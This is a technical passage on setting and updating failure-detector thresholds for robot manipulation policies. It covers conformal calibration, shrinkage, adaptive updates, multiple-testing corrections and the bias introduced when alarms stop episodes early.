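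A team that wants to compare several kinds of rule, such as adding a margin to the mean instead of the highest score, should choose between them on one set of tasks and compute the margin on another. Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, separate these steps in a similar scheme for cameras that inspect manufactured products, treating each product category as a task. They show that a method using only each category's false-alarm rate needs at least as many independent categories for 95% confidence as a single task needs successes. For a 10% target, that means at least 29 categories, even if none of them produces a false alarm.

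After assigning categories to the other roles, Thai and Nguyen had only three or four left for the final check, and none of their 960 configurations returned a usable threshold. All the configurations had the same shortage of categories, so the 960 failures should be counted as one. When they counted images instead of categories, 36.7% to 60.3% of cases received a threshold, depending on the datasets. That guarantee covers new images from the same mix of categories but does not cover images from a new category.

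### Whether a robot's tasks are a sample

Most robot teams have few tasks that qualify. SAFE's real-robot experiments held only three tasks out of training, and the largest of three tasks' thresholds has only a 75% chance of being high enough for a fourth task. Ten versions of picking up a block may also be little more useful than one if the next task is folding cloth.

People also choose the tasks and usually start with the easy ones, so a robot's newest task may be its hardest. By contrast, Mallick and colleagues tested their method on income data from survey areas drawn at random, which made the areas exchangeable by design. A team can check for a trend by listing the correct thresholds in the order the tasks arrived. If the order were random, the eighth, ninth and tenth tasks would each set a new record with probability 1/8, 1/9 and 1/10, so the chance of all three setting records would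 be 1 in 720. A run of records like that is a good reason not to rely on earlier tasks.

Even if exchangeability holds, an average over tasks can hide a very high false-alarm rate on one task, just as pooling two robots can hide a high rate on one of them. If the new task matters more than the others, the team should calibrate its threshold using only successful rollouts of that task.

### Shrinking the threshold towards earlier tasks

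A statistical model can produce a threshold from even fewer successes. Shrinkage pulls a noisy estimate for one task towards the average of all tasks, and pulls harder when the task has less data. Suppose the peak scores of successes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ within each task, and the task means follow another with mean M and standard deviation τ. After n successes with average peak x̄, the estimate of the new task's mean is

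w x̄ + (1 − w) M, where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²).

If M = 0.40, σ = τ = 0.10, and three new successes average 0.52, then w is 0.75 and the estimated mean is 0.49. With the remaining uncertainty about the mean included, the threshold is 0.63 for a 10% target and 0.75 for a 1% target. The rank rule would need 99 successes to set a threshold for the 1% target.

With only a few rollouts, the threshold depends partly on the model's assumptions, so errors in those assumptions cause errors in the threshold. If 3% of successes are fumbled recoveries that peak above 0.75, the threshold will miss the 1% target even if the curve fits the other successes well. The variation between tasks, τ, is also hard to estimate from a few tasks. If the team sets τ to 0.05 instead of 0.10, the 10% threshold falls to 0.59. If the new task's true mean is 0.52, that threshold would flag about 25% of successes, compared with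 13% for the threshold based on a τ of 0.10.

Mallick and colleagues note that such models typically make assumptions about the distributions within and between groups. Their own method blends a group's average with a prediction from other groups, much as shrinkage does, but then calibrates the result on held-out scores. A robot team can likewise replace the highest score in the construction above with the shrunken mean and take the margin from earlier tasks. A poor model then makes the margin larger, so the detector catches fewer failures, but the average guarantee requires only that the tasks be exchangeable, without assuming normal distributions.

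## Updating the threshold while the robot works

A threshold set from a few successes is provisional. Each labelled episode adds evidence once the robot starts work, but conditions may change. Ward and colleagues therefore call for adaptive calibration or refitting in long deployments. An operator can move the threshold slightly after each success, or recompute it only when the episode count reaches planned values.

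### A small step after each success

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, describe a detector, SFF, that moves its threshold τ after each successful episode and leaves it alone after a failed one. The rule is

τ ← τ + η(1[alarm] − α),

where 1[alarm] is 1 if the detector raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, and η is the step size. Peak scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005. These movements cancel out when one success in ten triggers an alarm.

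The rule corrects a low threshold much faster than a high one. Suppose successes on a new task have peak scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. The correct threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate is then 0.68, but the old threshold is 0.5. On average, each success moves the threshold about a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.68. After ten successes, the threshold is close to 0.68 and the detector has raised four or five false alarms.

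If the detector's scores on successful attempts at the new task instead peak between 0.1 and 0.3, the old threshold of 0.5 is too high. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 takes 40 successes without a false alarm, or about 111 attempts at a success rate of 36%.

### Adaptive conformal inference and its bound

The rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data that change over time, such as stock prices. Their version adjusts the quantile level and recalculates the threshold from past scores. SFF moves the threshold directly, as do Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*. Their theorem implies that after N successes, the share flagged so far differs from α by at most

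(1 + η)/(ηN).

The proof needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the threshold falls below 0, every success triggers an alarm, which raises the threshold. If it reaches 1, no success can trigger an alarm, so it falls. The threshold therefore stays within a range of width 1 + η. Its net change is η times the number of false alarms in excess of αN, so that excess is at most (1 + η)/η. Dividing by N gives the bound.

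The threshold's net change also gives the exact false-alarm rate so far. If the threshold has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 over 20 successes with a step size of 0.05, the detector has raised 0.1/0.05 = 2 more false alarms than intended. It must have flagged four of the 20 successes instead of two.

With η = 0.05 the bound is 21/N, which is almost uninformative early on. After 22 successes it allows a gap of 95 percentage points. It falls to 10 points after 210 successes, which takes about 583 attempts at a 36% success rate. Even then, a detector with a 10% target could have flagged anywhere from 0% to 20% of those successes. Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound can't be improved much without assuming something about the starting threshold. A good starting threshold usually keeps the actual gap much smaller.

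A larger step tightens the bound but makes the threshold less stable. With η = 0.2, 60 successes are enough for a 10-point bound, but each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.18.

### The threshold in use today

The bound limits the average over all past successes, so a low false-alarm rate on one task can offset a high rate on another. It also doesn't limit the current threshold's actual false-alarm rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with a constant step, the threshold will keep returning both to values that flag every success and to values that flag none, even if conditions never change. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens.

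In the example with peaks between 0.5 and 0.7, a single false alarm can change the realized rate by more than 20 percentage points. Over a long run, the realized rate averages 10% with a standard deviation of about 10 points. That spread is slightly wider than with a conformal threshold set once from nine successes, and it doesn't shrink with more data. Cutting the step to 0.005 reduces the standard deviation to about 3 points, but the 10-point bound then requires 2,010 successes.

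Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend steps that shrink over time. If conditions are stable and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold converges to the correct value. With small steps, the threshold adapts slowly to a change, so the operator can return to a larger step when conditions seem to have shifted. Good times to do this would be when the robot gets a new task, a new camera or a policy update.

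### False alarms in the SFF simulations

Jadhav and colleagues tested SFF on a small VLA, SmolVLA, in six sets of simulated tasks. Each stream began with 200 episodes under normal conditions, 140 to train the detector and 60 to set the first threshold. Blocks of 60 episodes followed, each with its own condition, such as dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera or worn gripper fingers. The detector received no signal when conditions changed.

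With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, SFF flagged 8.2% to 8.9% of successes, depending on the task set, while SAFE with its fixed band flagged 8.2% to 23.2%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the threshold, because the two detectors also use different scores. A version of SFF with a fixed score but the same moving threshold is a better test. It flagged 9% to 12% of successes in the first 20 episodes after a change, much like SFF itself. False alarms therefore seem to stay near the target mainly because of the threshold rule.

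The rule missed its false-alarm target when the light and the objects changed together. In those blocks, the false-alarm rate was 19% to 37% for SFF and 14% to 28% for the version with the fixed score. In two of the task sets, more than three quarters of the episodes with both changes failed. A block of 60 episodes then contains only 13 or 14 successes, so the rule has few chances to adjust the threshold. The long-run average still looked fine because most other blocks were close to the target.

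Jadhav and colleagues also tried updating the threshold after every episode, including failures. On one task set, this lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, from 8.2% under the success-only rule, but the share of failures caught fell from 94% to 29%. The modified rule adjusts the threshold to bring alarms to 10% of all episodes. If a third of episodes fail, a detector that catches most failures raises alarms in more than 10% of episodes, so the rule raises the threshold until the detector misses most failures. For a robot that fails 64% of the time, alarms on 10% of all episodes could cover at most 16% of its failures.

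### When the score must be refitted too

Changing the threshold can't help if the detector's scores don't rank failures above successes. Jadhav and colleagues tested detectors on 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real SO-101 arms. They replayed the runs in streams that each switched to another task or policy version, with no signal to the detector. They measured ranking within each task, which avoids the pooling problem described earlier. The detector with a fixed score had an average ROC-AUC of 62 on the task it was trained on and 53.6 after the switch, close to the 50 expected by chance.

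SFF also updates its score by refitting only the last linear layer of the detector's network after each episode, using both successes and failures. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the original while there are few outcomes to learn from. After the switch, SFF had an average ROC-AUC of 65.6. In the bell-curve model, at a 10% false-alarm rate, that would raise the detection rate from about 12% to about 24%, so the detector would still miss about three in four failures.

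SFF ranked no better than the fixed score in the first ten runs after a switch, with both at 53, but by runs 21 to 30 SFF was at 71 and the fixed score at 51. A detector that was told about the switch and retrained from scratch on the new task scored 61.3 over all the runs. Before the switch, however, refitting made the ranking worse, with SFF at 56 and the fixed score at 62. An operator should therefore refit only when the peak scores of recent successes and failures overlap more than they used to. In simulation the gains were smaller, 2 to 5 points on four of the five test sets and none on the fifth.

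These recordings give no evidence about false alarms on a real robot. Each stream had only five calibration runs, too few to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, so Jadhav and colleagues targeted 50% and did not report the actual rate.

Refitting the score conflicts with the exact rule because the stored episodes become training data and can no longer be rescored to set a threshold. The long-run bound still holds because it allows the score to change. An operator who wants a PAC guarantee has to stop refitting and then collect fresh successful episodes.

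### Recomputing at counts fixed in advance

If conditions are stable and the detector is frozen, an operator can instead apply the exact rule at planned numbers of successes, such as the 22, 38 and 52 given earlier for a 10% target with 90% confidence. The threshold stays fixed between these counts.

Resetting the threshold repeatedly raises the chance of a bad one, as does the option to stop collecting early. The chance that at least one of these three thresholds exceeds the target is 17.3%, which matters to an operator who will rely on each in turn. Dividing δ by three fixes this but requires more successes. Calculating the joint chance directly requires fewer successes than dividing δ, because it accounts for the data the three thresholds share.

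| Threshold | No correction | δ divided by three | Joint calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 22 | 33 | 28 |
| Second highest | 38 | 51 | 45 |
| Third highest | 52 | 66 | 60 |
| Chance that any threshold exceeds 10% | 17.3% | 6.1% | 9.8% |

The joint calculation therefore adds six to eight successes to each count. After the last planned count, the operator keeps the threshold.

Recomputing the threshold after every success, with no planned end, needs a stronger correction. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions, a correction designed for one fixed sample size will miss the target infinitely often. *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla, 2026) reports a similar effect for the ordinary conformal rule in 100 simulated streams of 100,000 points with a 10% target. The worst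 error rate in each stream averaged 16.2% with the ordinary rule and 11.0% with the paper's corrected rule.

Hultberg and colleagues give a correction that covers every sample size at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold meets the target, so the operator can look at any time and stop for any reason. At α = δ = 0.1, the correction gives a finite threshold only after 53 successes. With 100 successes, it allows only the second-highest score as the threshold, whereas the exact rule for a single look allows the sixth highest. Most robot teams would therefore do better with two or three planned recalculations.

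All of these corrections assume that conditions stay the same. The SFF rule doesn't, but it guarantees only the long-run average false-alarm rate. An operator could set thresholds using the schedule and track the SFF rule's count of false alarms to detect changes. If the count rises well above αN, conditions may have changed, and the schedule should restart with new successful rollouts.

### How alarms hide successes

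Every method so far assumes that the robot finishes the episode. In practice, an alarm often stops the robot first, so nobody learns whether the episode would have succeeded. As a result, episodes that scored high but would have succeeded are not recorded as successes.

Suppose the first threshold flags exactly 10% of the rollouts that would otherwise succeed, and each alarm stops the robot. The only successes recorded are then those whose scores stay below the threshold. If the operator recomputes a 10% threshold from these alone, it flags a tenth of them too, which raises the total flagged to 19% of the rollouts that would otherwise succeed. Repeating this with only the successes recorded since the last update raises the total to 27%, then 34%, then 41%. The operator can't see this in the recorded scores, because each new threshold flags 10% of the successes used to set it.

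The SFF rule does even worse, because it gets no data on false alarms. Each completed success lowers the threshold by 0.005, and nothing raises it. In the example with peaks between 0.5 and 0.7, 36 completed successes lower the threshold from 0.68 to 0.5, after which the detector stops every episode that would have succeeded.

The SFF experiments avoided this because alarms never stopped an episode. In one check, Jadhav and colleagues simulated stopping the robot at half of its alarms, and the ranking hardly changed. But they withheld the labels from those stopped episodes only when refitting the layer. The threshold was still updated with every outcome, so the check doesn't show whether the threshold rule would work with those outcomes missing.

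In *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024) study a similar problem in document search, where a user can confirm the right document only if the system shows it. They warn that ignoring cases where the right document stays hidden makes the estimate worse, which then hides more cases. Their algorithm starts with a cautious threshold, counts each hidden case as if its score were exactly at the threshold, and moves the threshold only in the less cautious direction. For a failure detector, this would mean starting with a high threshold and only lowering it.

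The method doesn't transfer directly to robots, because a stopped episode may have been a real failure, whereas in document search every hidden case is known to be a miss. An operator could count every stopped episode as a success that scored above the threshold, which would avoid underestimating false alarms. But if most stopped episodes were real failures, the threshold could never come down.

In a simulator, researchers can recover the missing outcomes. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of the robot and policy throughout each episode, then restored it and tried continuing or recovering. They also calculated when stopping and resetting the robot is worthwhile. Even a detector that recognized every failure immediately could flag only 2.0% to 3.3% of successes before the unnecessary resets outweighed the savings from stopping early. The calculation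 includes robot time and resets but not damage, so more false alarms could be worthwhile if the robot can break things. Still, a 10% false-alarm target may be too high if every alarm ends the attempt.

### Letting some alarms pass under supervision

On a real robot, an operator can recover some of the missing outcomes by letting the robot continue after a random share p of alarms while a person watches. Each success seen this way stands for 1/p successes that triggered alarms, so the SFF rule should raise the threshold by 0.045/p instead of 0.045. Successes without an alarm still lower it by 0.005. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) uses similar weighting when a robot receives expert feedback only some of the time.

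The average movement is then the same as if every episode had finished, but the individual steps are larger. Each observed false alarm raises the threshold by 0.09 if half of the alarms pass, and by 0.225 if a fifth pass. The larger step could stop the detector from raising alarms for dozens of episodes. A smaller η would shrink the steps, but the threshold would adapt more slowly. For randomly lost feedback, *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a long-run bound that also gets worse as p falls.

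The supervisor must choose which alarms to let pass at random, with a known probability. If the supervisor lets the robot continue only when the episode looks promising, successes will be overrepresented and the weighted rule will set the threshold too high. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) shows in simulation that an unweighted rule can appear to meet its target on the recorded cases while missing it on the cases the selection left out. Its correction requires that no unrecorded factor influence both the selection and the outcome.

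For scheduled recalculation, a simpler method is to choose in advance some episodes, for example one in five, in which the detector logs its alarms but does not stop the robot, and a person supervises. The successes from these episodes include the high-scoring ones, so the exact rule applies to them without weighting. At a 36% success rate, collecting 22 successes takes about 61 supervised episodes, or 306 episodes in all. A team that can supervise every episode at first would need only about 61.

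Some supervised episodes will be too dangerous to continue. If the person stops one that might have succeeded, the operator should count it as a success with an infinitely high score. If one of 45 successes is counted this way, the second-highest score is the highest of the 44 that the detector recorded.
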